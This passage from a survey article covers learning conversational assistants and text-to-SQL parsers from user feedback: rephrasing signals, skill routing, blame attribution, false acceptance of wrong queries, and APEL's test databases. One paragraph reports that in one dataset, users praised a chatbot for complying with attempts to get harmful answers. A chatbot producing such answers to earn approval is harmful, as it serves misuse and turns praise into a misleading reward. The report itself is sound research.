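These labels train a small model that reorders the parser's list of interpretations. Its training set has over 10 million requests, of which about 300,000 carry a new label. For the rest, the target is whatever the parser already chose. This keeps the assistant stable, and the new version gave the same ranking as the old one for over 99% of requests. Annotators then judged 200 requests per domain on which the two versions differed:

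| Domain | New version better | New version worse | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 77 | 25 | 26.0% |
| MyTasks | 82 | 36 | 23.0% |
| Multimedia-2 | 59 | 39 | 10.0% |
| Help | 42 | 22 | 10.0% |
| Multimedia-3 | 34 | 19 | 7.5% |
| ChitChat | 29 | 22 | 3.5% |
| DeviceControl | 8 | 4 | 2.0% |
| SmartHome | 14 | 10 | 2.0% |
| Shopping | 9 | 7 | 1.0% |
| Multimedia-1 | 13 | 12 | 0.5% |
| All | 367 | 196 | 8.5% |

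Only the gains in the first five domains are statistically significant. In about 71% of all cases, the annotators found the two versions equally good or equally bad. Since the versions differ on fewer than 1% of requests, a net gain of 8.5% amounts to less than one request in a thousand, assuming the sample reflects the mix of real traffic. Park and colleagues intend the method to run every week, so small gains could add up.

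An A/B test gave much more favourable results than the annotators' judgments. On about 20 intents, the defect rate among requests that the two versions treated differently fell from 72.9% to 42.2%. The annotators preferred the new version in 18% of their cases and the old one in 10%. The two samples cover different requests, which may explain some of the gap. But the A/B test also counted defects with the same detector that supplied the training signal, while the annotators judged the interpretation itself.

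Some of the losses come from the new version favoring popular requests. A customer who was trying one kind of content said "Play Wings of Fire", and the new version chose a different kind of media. Park and colleagues suspect that most people who make similar requests want that other kind.

### Choosing which skill handles a request

Learning from rephrasings works only when enough people rephrase. Kachuee, Nam and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, point out that a customer may abandon the dialogue instead. They train the component that picks a skill and an interpretation for each request, using inverse propensity scoring. The reward is a satisfaction score that combines customers' behaviour with the predictions of other models. Their router has real propensities because it samples from its probabilities,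 though it departs from its top choice on fewer than 0.3% of requests.

The danger is that a retrained router suddenly sends requests somewhere new and breaks what used to work. Kachuee and colleagues therefore train two models, one that maximises the reward and one that copies the current router, and they mix them separately for each intent. If the reward model agrees with the current router 80% of the time and the minimum is 90%, the copying model handles a share of

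$$\frac{0.90 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = 0.5$$

of the requests. Before each release, they estimate the new router's reward from the log, and a person investigates if it breaks any of a set of limits.

They tested this on about 6 million customers, releasing one new router a week for four weeks. The comparison system learned from rephrasings, using the approach of Park and colleagues. The reward rose over the first three routers and fell with the fourth. The estimate from the log had predicted this drop, but they released the fourth router because the drop was within the limits.

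Kachuee and Lee (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*, build the limits into the training. In one configuration, the new router must match the old one on at least 99% of shopping requests and at least 80% of knowledge questions. In an A/B test with a 99% minimum everywhere, their method raised the reward by 0.19%, while the two-model method left it practically unchanged.

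Nobody outside Amazon can check the online results for rewriting, relabelling or routing, because the company's researchers measured them on private logs, using detectors and reward functions that they describe only in outline. Kachuee and Lee say they publish only relative and normalised figures, for privacy and business reasons, so an outsider cannot tell how often Alexa fails.

### One complaint, several suspects

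Falke and Lehnen (2021), in *Feedback Attribution for Counterfactual Bandit Learning in Multi-Domain Spoken Language Understanding*, also work at Amazon, but they used public datasets, so others can repeat the experiments. They study a parser in which a domain classifier picks the domain, and each domain has its own models for intents and slots. In their example, a customer says "remind me in a month", the domain classifier gives Alarm a probability of 0.5 and Reminder 0.4, and the assistant sets an alarm. The customer objects, "no, not an alarm".

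The complaint is a single mark for the whole interpretation, and three things remain unclear:

- **The model.** The domain classifier, the intent model or the slot model may have made the mistake.
- **The word.** The slot model labels every word, and most of its labels may be right.
- **The training data.** If the domain was wrong, it is unknown which domain's intent and slot models should learn from the request.

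Passing the complaint to every model penalizes many correct choices. Falke and Lehnen trained a first parser on 5% of each dataset and used it to label the rest. They simulated feedback with a program that gave each output +1 if it was entirely correct and −1 otherwise. On the SNIPS dataset, this parser chose the right domain for 97.5% of test requests but got the whole interpretation right for only 57.9%. At least 94% of the failures therefore had the right domain, and giving every model a −1 for them would train the domain classifier away from a correct choice.

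Their propensity-based method divides the blame in proportion to each model's uncertainty, which is one minus the probability of its output. If the domain, intent and slots had probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the uncertainties would be 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and the domain classifier would take about 71% of the blame. This assumes that models assign low probabilities to their mistakes. When a model makes a mistake with high confidence, the blame shifts to components that were right. Every model also receives some blame, even when its output was correct.

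Their advantage-based method first trains another model to predict the feedback for any combination of domain, intent and slots. It then changes one part at a time. Suppose the predicted feedback is −0.8 for the intent the parser chose, and 0.6 and −0.7 for the two alternatives. The average is −0.3, so the intent model receives $-0.8 - (-0.3) = -0.5$. If changing the intent made no difference to the prediction, the intent model would receive 0.

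The method has trouble when two parts are wrong together. A wrong domain always means a wrong intent, because each domain has its own intents. Changing only the domain would leave the whole interpretation wrong, so a perfect predictor would give −1 to every alternative and assign no blame to the domain classifier.

The table shows the percentage of test requests the parser got entirely right after training. For each request, the log held either the first parser's single best guess or five outputs drawn at random from its probabilities. TOP is the second dataset.

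| Use of the feedback | SNIPS, best guess | SNIPS, five samples | TOP, best guess | TOP, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parser, before feedback | 57.87 | 57.87 | 76.07 | 76.07 |
| Same mark for every model | 49.60 | 45.73 | 74.78 | 69.51 |
| Positive marks only | 78.14 | 82.53 | 87.14 | 89.51 |
| Blame by uncertainty | 75.38 | 78.99 | 86.11 | 88.17 |
| Blame by predicted feedback | 77.47 | 81.77 | 86.97 | 89.55 |
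| Perfect blame | 89.09 | 94.53 | 91.06 | 92.02 |

Neither way of dividing the blame beat ignoring every complaint, except for a lead of 0.04 points on TOP, which is far smaller than the variation between runs. Falke and Lehnen see potential in their method when the logged outputs are more varied, since even with five samples they usually repeated the best guess. With the best guess on SNIPS, assigning blame perfectly scored 11 points higher than using positive marks alone, so complaints could be much more useful if someone knew which part each one referred to. Real complaints would be less useful than these simulated ones, which were never mistaken.

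*Self Healing Through Error Detection Attribution and Retraining* uses rules and a trained model to decide which errors the domain classifier caused, then adds those requests to the classifier's training data. This significantly improved results on most of nine domains.

### What customers' behaviour leaves out

A customer's silence is the least reliable part of the signal. The first rewriting system counts a session as successful unless something shows that it failed. If a customer gets the wrong song and lets it play, the system records a false acceptance, even though the customer never said yes.

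Some of the dissatisfaction that these signals miss appears later. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a study by Apple researchers, took one request from each of about 14,000 smartphone users, had people judge whether the assistant's answer had helped, and compared how soon similar users came back. After an unhelpful answer, users were up to 3.2 percentage points less likely to return, with the largest difference about 24 hours later. Rewriting software that cuts its sessions at 45 seconds cannot detect this. The study was not a randomised experiment, so its result depends on having accounted for everything that affects both the quality of an answer and the user's habits. Its data are private.

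Xiu and colleagues found that new users learn what the assistant can do and adjust the scope and wording of their requests. Some stop using it. Both changes remove failures from the log, so the measured success rate can rise while the parser stays the same. They also leave the learning methods with fewer examples of the requests that the parser handles worst.

People also interrupt or rephrase after a correct result. A customer may say "stop" because they dislike a song, or because the phone rang while they were enjoying it. Someone who asks for one song and then another may want both. With millions of customers, this random noise largely averages out, but errors that many customers share do not, as the Lil Wayne example shows.

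Averaging also works against people with unusual requests. Ponnusamy and colleagues list the change from "play rumer" to "play rumor by lee brice" among their good rewrites, but Rumer is also a British singer, and her listeners would get a different artist. Falke and Lehnen warn that training on feedback can favour the largest groups of users and that some people might deliberately change their behaviour to influence the system.

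### The same signal in chatbots

Chatbots built on large language models receive longer and more varied follow-up messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback on the previous answer, most of it negative. With their improved instructions, GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the feedback messages in full conversations, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback.

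Liu and colleagues found that praise was a risky signal too. In one of the two collections they studied, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get harmful answers, and users praised the chatbot for complying. The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints and used the content of those complaints to generate better answers for training. This helped on a test with short questions but not on one with longer, more complex tasks.

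*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) offers a way to find out which words a complaint refers to. In its example, a user asks for a YES or NO on whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies "I said YES or NO only." The method then calculates how likely the model would have been to write each token $y_i$ of its answer if it had known the complaint $o$ in advance:

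$$\log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the conversation before the answer and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer already written. Training raises the probability of tokens that become more likely and lowers that of tokens that become less likely. In the example, the surplus words after "YES" would lose probability, but "YES" itself would not. This assigns blame to specific parts of the answer, as Falke and Lehnen needed, but it depends on the model understanding the complaint correctly. The method also doesn't check whether the complaint is justified, so a mistaken one would change the model just as a justified one would.

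## How often people approve a wrong query

Every method that learns from users' judgements needs most of those judgements to be right, but few researchers have checked whether they are. The 6.3% false acceptance rate in the academic search trial probably comes from a single wrong approval, and Lawrence and Riezler published no such rate for their map queries. Three studies of people working with SQL add some evidence, but none had non-expert users approve answers to their own questions, so their figures are only a rough guide to the feedback a deployed parser would receive.

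### Judging and repairing hard queries

Eyal, Bachar and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing*, ran the test closest to an approval flag. They took 22 of the harder questions from Spider, each with a query written by a parser. Half of the queries returned the expected result. Four software engineers with more than five years' experience, none of them an SQL expert, judged whether each query matched its question.

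The engineers saw half of the queries in SQL and half in Query Plan Language (QPL), in which a query is a series of numbered steps. For one question, about the official language of the country whose head of state is Beatrix, the QPL query finds that country in one table, reads a second table of languages, keeps the official ones, and joins the two results.

| | SQL | QPL |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong queries that the engineers recognised as wrong | 50% | 53% |
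| Right queries that they recognised as right | 25% | 79% |
| All judgements that were correct | 34% | 67% |
| Average time per query | 132 seconds | 123 seconds |

The engineers therefore accepted 50% of the wrong queries in SQL and 47% in QPL. Eyal and colleagues report that QPL improved detection of incorrect queries, but only by three percentage points. Nearly all of the gain came from the engineers rejecting fewer correct queries.

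The sample is very small. The overall 34% is not the average of 50% and 25%, so the engineers cannot have judged equal numbers of right and wrong SQL queries. The percentages fit 44 judgements, 16 of wrong queries and 28 of right ones. If so, the engineers accepted 8 of 16 wrong queries, which is compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 75%. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of queries (22 in the text, 20 in a caption), and the difference between the languages just missed the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.06). A query counted as right if it returned the expected result, so an engineer who rejected a spurious query would have been marked wrong. Software engineers also read code as part of their job, which most users of a parser do not.

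In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2023), Ning, Tian and colleagues asked 26 people from one American university to repair queries that were all wrong. Nine participants were SQL novices, ten were intermediate and seven experienced. Each worked for 45 minutes and completed 22 queries on average. For each query, the software randomly offered one of four kinds of help: the result and an SQL editor, a step-by-step explanation, a diagram of the query, or a chatbot that asked about likely errors.

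Participants repaired 56% of the queries overall, but only 30% of the hard ones. The rate ranged from 53% with the chatbot to 60% with the diagram, and the differences were not significant. With about 140 queries for each kind of help, the study could easily have missed a real gain of ten points.

The study also had a flaw that could hide such a gain. Ning and colleagues counted a query as repaired without help if the participant ignored the help on offer. Experienced participants ignored the step-by-step explanations 47% of the time and novices 14%, so experienced participants did a disproportionate share of the work counted as unaided.

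These figures measure repair, and a user can notice an error without being able to fix it. Most participants thought the step-by-step explanations helped them find errors, but half thought the explanations were no use for fixing them. That is encouraging for approval flags, which only require users to notice that something is wrong. But the participants were there to fix errors, and someone who just wants an answer would probably look less carefully. The closest thing to an approval in this study was moving on without changing the query. Ning and colleagues removed these cases, less than 10% of the data, as skipped tasks. Some of those participants may have seen nothing wrong, and others may have given up.

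### Wrong answers that look like answers

One of Ning's participants realised that a query was faulty because it returned nothing, but many wrong queries do return results. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave the same 12 questions to 20 people who knew at least basic SQL, most of them working data analysts. Ten wrote SQL by hand in Snowflake, a commercial database platform. The other ten used a tool in which a language model wrote the query, and they could read it, edit it or ask for another before running it.

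People using the language model submitted the right query for 46% of the questions, compared with 64% for those working by hand. The difference is not quite significant (p = 0.08), and its 95% interval runs from a 39-point loss with the language model to a 2-point gain. One participant's tool timed out on 11 of the 12 questions, and without that session the figures are 50% and 64%. People using the language model spent about 31% less time per question, so both groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour.

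| Submitted answers | With the language model | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55 | 77 |
| Wrong, but ran and returned a plausible result | 34 | 26 |
| Query failed to run | 11 | 12 |
| Empty result | 5 | 2 |
| No answer | 11 | 1 |
| Wrong, but impossible to classify | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 120 | 120 |

In both groups, people failed most often because a wrong query returned a plausible result. One question asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people with the language model submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in the name, which also counts Ansel Adams and Douglas Adams. The query returned 39, but the right answer was 21.

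A participant who submits a query has, in a sense, approved it. If an operator discarded every submission that visibly failed, along with the few that were impossible to classify, and trained a parser on the rest, many of the training queries would be wrong. The errors would include 34 of the 89 queries written with the language model (38%) and 26 of the 103 written by hand (25%). But submitting a query is a weaker endorsement than marking it correct, especially as every participant received $100 regardless of accuracy. These figures also don't measure how often people accept a wrong query when they see one, because the logs do not include the queries that participants rejected.

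Ipeirotis and Zheng also asked participants to think aloud, and 11 of the 20 recordings were clear enough to analyse. They compared what people said during a task with whether the final query was right:

| Remarks during the task | Right, with the language model | Right, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Some satisfaction | 57% | 65% |
| No satisfaction | 38% | 67% |
| Some confusion | 31% | 57% |
| No confusion | 67% | 88% |

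In both groups, confusion was associated with wrong answers, while satisfaction had no significant association with correctness. This suggests that signs of trouble may be more useful implicit feedback than signs of approval. The comparison is rough, however, because only four of the recordings came from people using the language model, and the remarks included comments on intermediate steps as well as on the final result.

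The first version of the paper reported the opposite result, that the language model raised accuracy from 50% to 75%. Ipeirotis and Zheng later rebuilt the analysis from the raw data and could not trace the old figures to any graded submissions. They have since published the data and scripts, so others can check the new figures. These figures come from 20 people who could read SQL, working on three fairly small databases with hints that named the columns to use. People who cannot read SQL could not have checked the queries this way, and the study did not measure how often they would approve a wrong query.

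### What customers' ratings are worth

Paid participants at least try to answer the question that researchers ask, whereas customers may be thinking about something else. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) analysed about 148,000 ratings from eBay customers, who, like a parser's users, judged a single output. Customers could hover over a translated product title to see the original and give the translation one to five stars. The ratings covered 69,412 titles translated from English into Spanish.

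Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average ratings did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1). The annotators also barely agreed with each other, scoring 0.12 on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Product titles are mostly strings of keywords, so even experts find it hard to judge how good a translation is.

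Three other annotators had the easier task of saying whether they agreed with a customer's rating. They agreed with 42.3% of a balanced sample of 2,000, mostly with the high ratings and seldom with the low ones. Customers gave one star to a title for bean seeds that experts rated 4.66. Half the titles in the full log had five stars, so agreement there was probably higher. For these translations, customers' high ratings were more reliable than their low ones. A low rating might reflect the photograph, the product or a bad experience with the purchase, and some customers may have given misleading ratings on purpose.

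Training on the star ratings did not significantly improve the translations. The researchers also trained a model to predict the ratings, as Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler recommend for outputs nobody has judged. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at only 0.10, compared with 0.87 when it learned to predict scores computed by a program. In their 2020 paper on offline learning, Kreutzer and colleagues give the eBay log as an example of feedback that may be too noisy to learn from.

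A signal from customers' searches worked better. When a customer searched in Spanish, eBay translated the search into English, found matching products and showed their titles in Spanish. If the customer clicked on a title, the method scored the title's translation by how well it matched the words of the search. In one case, a customer typed "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that contained "bicicleta" but a different word for lock, so the translation scored 0.5. Training on 164,065 such clicks improved the translations and the results on the search task.

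The customer chose those words before seeing any translation, so a photograph or a fluent but wrong title could not have influenced the choice. A parser's operator could use questions in a similar way, for instance by checking that an approved query contains the year in the question. This check would catch the query that left out "2016" even if every user approved it.

More careful raters also help. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) asked 16 students fluent in German and English to rate 800 translations of TED talks from 1 to 5. Another 14 students chose the better translation in each pair. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.23 for the ratings and 0.24 for the choices. When the same students judged some items a second time, their agreement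 with themselves was only 0.40 for the ratings and 0.51 for the choices.

Correcting for each rater's tendency to score high or low raised the agreement on ratings to 0.28. Keeping only the eight students whose own ratings were most consistent raised it to 0.51. Training on the corrected ratings improved the translation system by more than one BLEU point, which training on the much larger eBay log had not done. The two experiments used different texts and systems, but the contrast suggests that a few reliable judgements can be more useful than many careless ones.

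Choosing consistent raters would not remove every kind of error, because a user who always overlooks a missing year will give the same wrong mark twice. Like a parser's users, the students found omissions hard to judge, while obvious mistakes, such as overly literal translations, made judging easier.

### The share of approved pairs that are wrong

How much false acceptance matters depends on how often the parser is wrong. Suppose a parser translates a share $a$ of the questions correctly. Users approve a share $f$ of the wrong queries and reject a share $m$ of the right ones. Of all the questions, $a(1-m)$ then end in an approved right query and $(1-a)f$ in an approved wrong one. The share of approved pairs that are wrong is therefore

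$$c = \frac{(1-a)f}{a(1-m) + (1-a)f}$$

In the last stage of the academic search trial, users approved 63.5% of the answers. That fits a parser that was right 65% of the time, if $m$ was 6.1% and $f$ was 6.3%, the rates that Iyer and colleagues reported. Per 1,000 questions, users would then approve about 610 of the 650 right queries and 22 of the 350 wrong ones, so 3.5% of the approved pairs would be wrong. In the first stage, users approved only 25% of the answers, which fits an accuracy of 21%. If they made mistakes at the same rates, they approved about 197 right queries and 50 wrong ones per 1,000 questions, so 20% of the approved pairs were wrong.

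The table also shows two higher rates of false acceptance. One is 30%, about the highest plausible rate given that one of 16 wrong queries was approved. The other is 50%, the rate at which Eyal's engineers accepted wrong SQL. False rejection stays at 6.1% in both cases.

| Accuracy of the parser | $f$ = 6.3% | $f$ = 30% | $f$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 20% | 55% | 67% |
| 65% | 3.5% | 15% | 22% |
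| 90% | 0.7% | 3.4% | 5.6% |

Training on approvals is therefore riskiest for a weak parser, even though it has the most to learn. If a parser is right 21% of the time and users approve 30% of its wrong queries, more than half of the approved queries would be wrong.

These figures apply to bandit-to-supervised conversion. In the academic search trial, the programmer's corrections meant that every question added a pair to the training set. If the programmer made no mistakes, the share of wrong pairs was only $(1-a)f$, which is 5% instead of 20% for the weak parser. The share is lower because the corrected pairs made the training set larger.

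The accuracy and the error rates must also refer to the same queries. If the 6.3% covers only the queries that ran, as the published figures suggest, the accuracy to use for the last stage is 86%. One approved pair in 94, or about 1%, is then wrong.

The formula can also be written in terms of odds:

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{1-a}{a} \cdot \frac{f}{1-m}$$

Approval multiplies the odds that a query is wrong by $f/(1-m)$, which is about 0.07 with the rates from the search trial. If users approve wrong queries more often than right ones, the factor is above 1, and keeping only the approved queries gives worse training data than keeping them all.

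When Eyal's engineers read SQL, they approved 50% of the wrong queries and 25% of the right ones. If they judged the output of a parser that is right 65% of the time, 52% of the queries they approved would be wrong, compared with 35% of all its queries. With QPL, 24% of the approved queries would be wrong. The engineers caught hardly any more wrong queries with QPL, but they rejected fewer right ones. False rejections add no wrong queries to the training data, but in large numbers they raise the proportion of wrong queries by keeping right ones out. The engineers made few judgements, so their rates are more useful for illustrating the arithmetic than for predicting what other people would do.

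### What the formula leaves out

The value of $f$ depends on which mistakes the parser makes as well as on the users, though the formula treats it as a property of the users alone. For example, a parser might get 35 of 100 questions wrong. In 30 cases it returns the wrong type of thing, such as authors instead of papers, and no user approves the result. In the other five it leaves out a condition, and users approve two of those. False acceptance is then 2 in 35, or about 6%. If training removes all the type errors and none of the omissions, only the five omissions remain, and users still approve two of them. False acceptance rises to 40%, though the users are as careful as before.

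The errors left in a strong parser may therefore be the hardest to see. If accuracy rose from 65% to 90% while false acceptance rose from 6.3% to 30%, the share of approved pairs that are wrong would stay at about 3.5%. An operator who assumed that false acceptance was still 6.3% would expect that share to fall to 0.7%.

The mix of errors seems to have changed since the search trial, where about two thirds of the incorrect queries failed to run. In the study by Ipeirotis and Zheng, only 11 of the 65 wrong submissions from people using a language model failed to run, and 34 returned a plausible result. The two results are not directly comparable, because those participants could repair or replace a failing query before submitting it, while users of the search system could not. None of these studies measured false acceptance for the same users as a parser improved, so we don't know how fast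 it rises.

An average also doesn't show which questions the wrong pairs come from. In the example with 22 wrong approvals per 1,000 questions, suppose all 22 come from 40 questions that mention a year, and the parser leaves out the year in 30 of them. Users then approve 22 wrong queries and about nine right ones. Overall, 3.5% of the approved pairs are wrong, but among questions with a year about 70% are, and the parser would learn to ignore years. Random mistakes scattered over many kinds of question would do much less harm.

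The formula also assumes that every user gives a verdict. If an operator counts silence as approval, errors that users notice but don't report also become false acceptances.

The formula gives the true share of wrong pairs only if $a$, $f$ and $m$ all refer to queries. If they refer to answers, the true share is higher than the formula gives, because spurious queries count as right.

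## Non-programmers who choose the right answer on a small test database

Even a careful user will accept a spurious query, because the answer it returns is right. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*. Their system, APEL, creates a tiny database on which the parser's candidate queries return different results, then asks a person which result answers the question.

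One example is "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets." A faulty query returns every first name shared by a dog owner and a cat owner, even if they are different students. Even SQL experts can miss the mistake. APEL can show a database in which Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat. The faulty query returns "Alice", although neither student owns both. Anyone who picks a result without "Alice" gives evidence against that query without reading any SQL.

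### From candidates to a label

APEL labels a question in five steps:

1. Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on code, writes 4,000 queries for the question. It works from the layout of the database and a few example questions with their queries. APEL discards queries that don't run and groups those that return the same results on 1,000 random databases. The 16 most frequent groups become the candidates, and each group's share of the total is its starting weight.
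2. The system searches for a small database that separates the candidates.
3. A person sees the question, the database and up to six different results in random order, followed by "none of the above", and picks one.
4. The system raises the weights of the candidates that return the chosen result and lowers the others.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until one candidate has a weight above 0.9, the person has answered three times, or the search finds no useful database.

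The candidate with the highest weight becomes the label. The fourth step applies Bayes' rule. If $i_t$ is the database in round $t$, $s(i_t)$ the result of candidate $s$ on it, and $r_t$ the choice of annotator $a_t$, the new weight is

$$p_t(s) \propto p_{t-1}(s)\; p\big(r_t \mid a_t, s(i_t)\big)$$

The last factor is the probability that the annotator would make this choice if $s$ were the right query. During the sessions, APEL modeled the annotator as finding the right result with probability 0.7 and otherwise picking at random. A mistaken choice therefore lowers the right query's weight but never reduces it to zero.

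To choose a database, APEL needs to know how much it would learn from the annotator's choice before the annotator makes it. It measures uncertainty about the right query by the entropy $H(p) = -\sum_s p(s) \log_2 p(s)$, in bits, and looks for the database with the largest expected drop:

$$\mathrm{IG}(i_t) = H(p_{t-1}) - \mathbb{E}_{r_t}\big[H(p_t)\big]$$

This is the expected information gain. It is zero when all candidates return the same result.

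The search generates many large random databases, keeps the most informative one, and deletes 5% of its rows at a time, trying to preserve the information gain, until at most 30 rows remain. This procedure alone can produce databases that confuse people, such as a table with a single student, where "the youngest" has no real meaning. APEL therefore copies values from the benchmark's sample data and adds simplified queries to the candidates, such as a version without the minimum. The search then favours tables on which removing the minimum changes the result.

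### A tie for the youngest student

Suppose the parser proposes three queries for the question "Who is the youngest student?", with weights made up for this example. Two test databases each contain three students. In the first, Ana is 19, Ben is 21 and Cleo is 23. In the second, Ana and Ben are both 19.

| Candidate | Starting weight | Result without a tie | Result with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by age and return one name (`ORDER BY age LIMIT 1`) | 0.5 | Ana | Ana |
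| Return everyone with the lowest age | 0.3 | Ana | Ana, Ben |
| Return the lowest age | 0.2 | 19 | 19 |

The starting weights have an entropy of 1.49 bits. If the annotator never made mistakes, the first database would yield 0.72 bits, because it can only separate the third query from the other two, and the second would yield all 1.49 bits. With the allowance for error, and leaving out "none of the above" for simplicity, the gains are 0.26 and 0.61 bits, so APEL shows the second database, which has the tie.

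With three results on the screen, the annotator picks the right one with probability $0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8$ and each of the others with probability 0.1. If the choice is "Ana, Ben", the weights become

$$0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05, \qquad 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24, \qquad 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$$

and, after rescaling, 0.16, 0.77 and 0.06. No candidate has reached 0.9, so APEL asks again. A second choice of the same kind, on another database with a tie, lifts the query that returns everyone to 0.96.

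If the annotator had clicked "Ana" by mistake, the query that returns one name would have risen to 0.89. Two correct choices after that would still have raised the right query to 0.82.

In a real school with only one youngest student, the first two queries return the same name, so a user's approval of the answer would not show which query is right.

### Eleven students and 240 questions

Zhong and colleagues first replaced the annotator with a program that always chose correctly, treating Spider's own queries as the truth. They used about 520 Spider questions:

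| Method | Right query |
|---|---|
| Codex's top candidate | 72% |
| One choice on Spider's sample database | 86% |
| One choice on an APEL database | 81% |
| Up to three choices on APEL databases | 91% |
| Right query somewhere among the candidates | 94% |

The sample databases held 33,295 rows on average, far more than a person could check. Even a judge who always picked the correct result on them ended up with the wrong query for 14% of questions. For most of these, the right query was among the candidates, but a wrong one with more weight returned the same result. APEL's databases led to fewer wrong queries, with an average of ten rows per question in total.

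For the test with people, Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who had never used SQL and were not studying computer science. The students watched a 12-minute tutorial and labelled 240 Spider questions in units of 30. On average, 2.5 students worked on each question, and each made 1.84 choices about it. The databases they saw had about eight rows.

| Share of right queries | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
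|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider's expert annotators | 93% | 78% | 63% | 50% | 75% |
| Codex's top candidate | 78% | 65% | 43% | 36% | 59% |
| APEL with one student per question | 75% | 71% | 65% | 49% | 67% |
| APEL with all students | 83% | 80% | 73% | 47% | 75% |
| Right query among the candidates | 91% | 91% | 92% | 69% | 88% |

The 16-point gain over Codex amounts to about 38 questions, too many to be chance. The students picked the right result only 72% of the time, so the method depended on combining their choices. After the sessions, Zhong and colleagues estimated an error rate for each student and each database without using gold queries. This gave more weight to students who tended to agree with the others and with Codex, so it would not correct a mistake that most students shared.

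The row for one student is closer to a deployed parser, where only the person who asked the question can answer. It uses one randomly chosen student's choices and discards every candidate that conflicts with them, without allowing for the student's mistakes. This loses half of the gain over Codex, and on easy questions it does no better than Codex alone.

### What the experts had got wrong

The 75% for Spider's experts is measured against a new gold standard. Two of the researchers worked through all 240 questions with APEL, discussed their disagreements, and replaced Spider's query wherever they judged their own choice strictly better. They replaced 61, and Spider's corresponding author endorsed the changes. A mistake that none of APEL's databases exposed would still count as correct. The experts had also written their queries without a parser, so the equal scores are for people working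 alone and people working with a language model.

The mistakes would rarely show on ordinary data:

- For "Who is the youngest person?", Spider's query sorted by age and returned one name, ignoring ties.
- For a list of singers with their numbers of concerts, it left out singers who had given none.
- For the number of countries with a republican government, it counted "Republic" and missed "Federal Republic".
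- For "Which recording company was founded the earliest?", it returned the company of the earliest-founded orchestra. The database didn't record when companies were founded.

APEL can't label the last question correctly either, because it has no option for questions the database can't answer. One student reported the problem in a comment box.

According to Zhong and colleagues, Spider's creators preferred short, plausible queries because the parsers of 2018 were weak. Studies that score answers against the original queries, such as the trial with engineers by Eyal and colleagues, can score answers incorrectly where those queries are wrong.

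### Does it prevent false acceptance?

With an approval flag, a careless user who always says yes approves every mistake the parser makes. APEL doesn't reveal which result came from the query the parser ranked highest, and it shows the results in random order, so careless clicks are spread across them. This removes the bias towards yes, but careless users still make mistakes.

Choosing the right test also makes a yes-or-no answer more informative. In a second experiment, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4 write regular expressions, which are patterns that accept some strings of text and reject others. Each question asked whether the correct pattern should accept a given string. GPT-4's top candidate was right 64% of the time. One method asked about strings that the top candidate accepted, much like asking a user to approve a parser's best guess. With up to three perfect answers, this method reached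 68%, while asking about the strings with the highest information gain reached 77%. No method could do better with those candidates, because only 77% of the candidate lists contained the right pattern.

The students' labels were still wrong for a quarter of the questions. For nearly half of these, Codex had not produced the right query, so no choice of result could have helped. Suppose instead that users judged Codex's answers directly, rejecting 6.1% of the right queries and approving 30% of the wrong ones (a rate that the academic search trial does not rule out). Of every 100 questions, they would approve about 55 right queries and 12 wrong ones, whereas APEL produced 75 right labels and 25 wrong ones. APEL's training data would contain a larger share of errors, 25% against 18%, but it would also contain corrections for many questions that the parser got wrong, which approvals cannot provide.

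Zhong and colleagues suggest training on all the candidates in proportion to their final weights, so that doubtful labels count for less. They did not train a parser on APEL's labels or compare the cost of those labels with that of expert labels.

Each unit of 30 questions took a student one to two hours, or two to four minutes per question. Each label required an average of 2.5 students, so it took five to ten minutes of work in total. Some students found the task boring, and some questions required adding numbers such as 170,115 and 50,456. Other questions were vague. For example, students asked to count Kyle's friends did not know what to do when the database contained two Kyles.

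A user asking their own question would know which Kyle they meant. But unlike the students in the study, they would have no tutorial or bonus for accuracy, and they would have to answer questions about invented students before learning anything about the real ones. They might also have to wait for the searches, which Zhong and colleagues ran in advance. These took about 100 hours of processor time for the 240 questions, or 25 minutes per question.

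### Letting a language model choose the answer

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with non-programmers and a stronger parser. Later systems for SQL have mostly kept the test database and replaced the person with a language model. In *Using LLM to select the right SQL Query from candidates* (2024), an algorithm generates new databases from the original one and the candidate queries. A language model only predicts the answer to the question on these databases, and the system ranks the candidates by how well their results match it. In *DPC* (Li, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a model builds a database on which the two leading candidates disagree, then writes a Python program to answer the question on that database. The system picks the candidate whose result is closer to the program's. Its accuracy was up to 2.2 points higher than that of strong competing methods.

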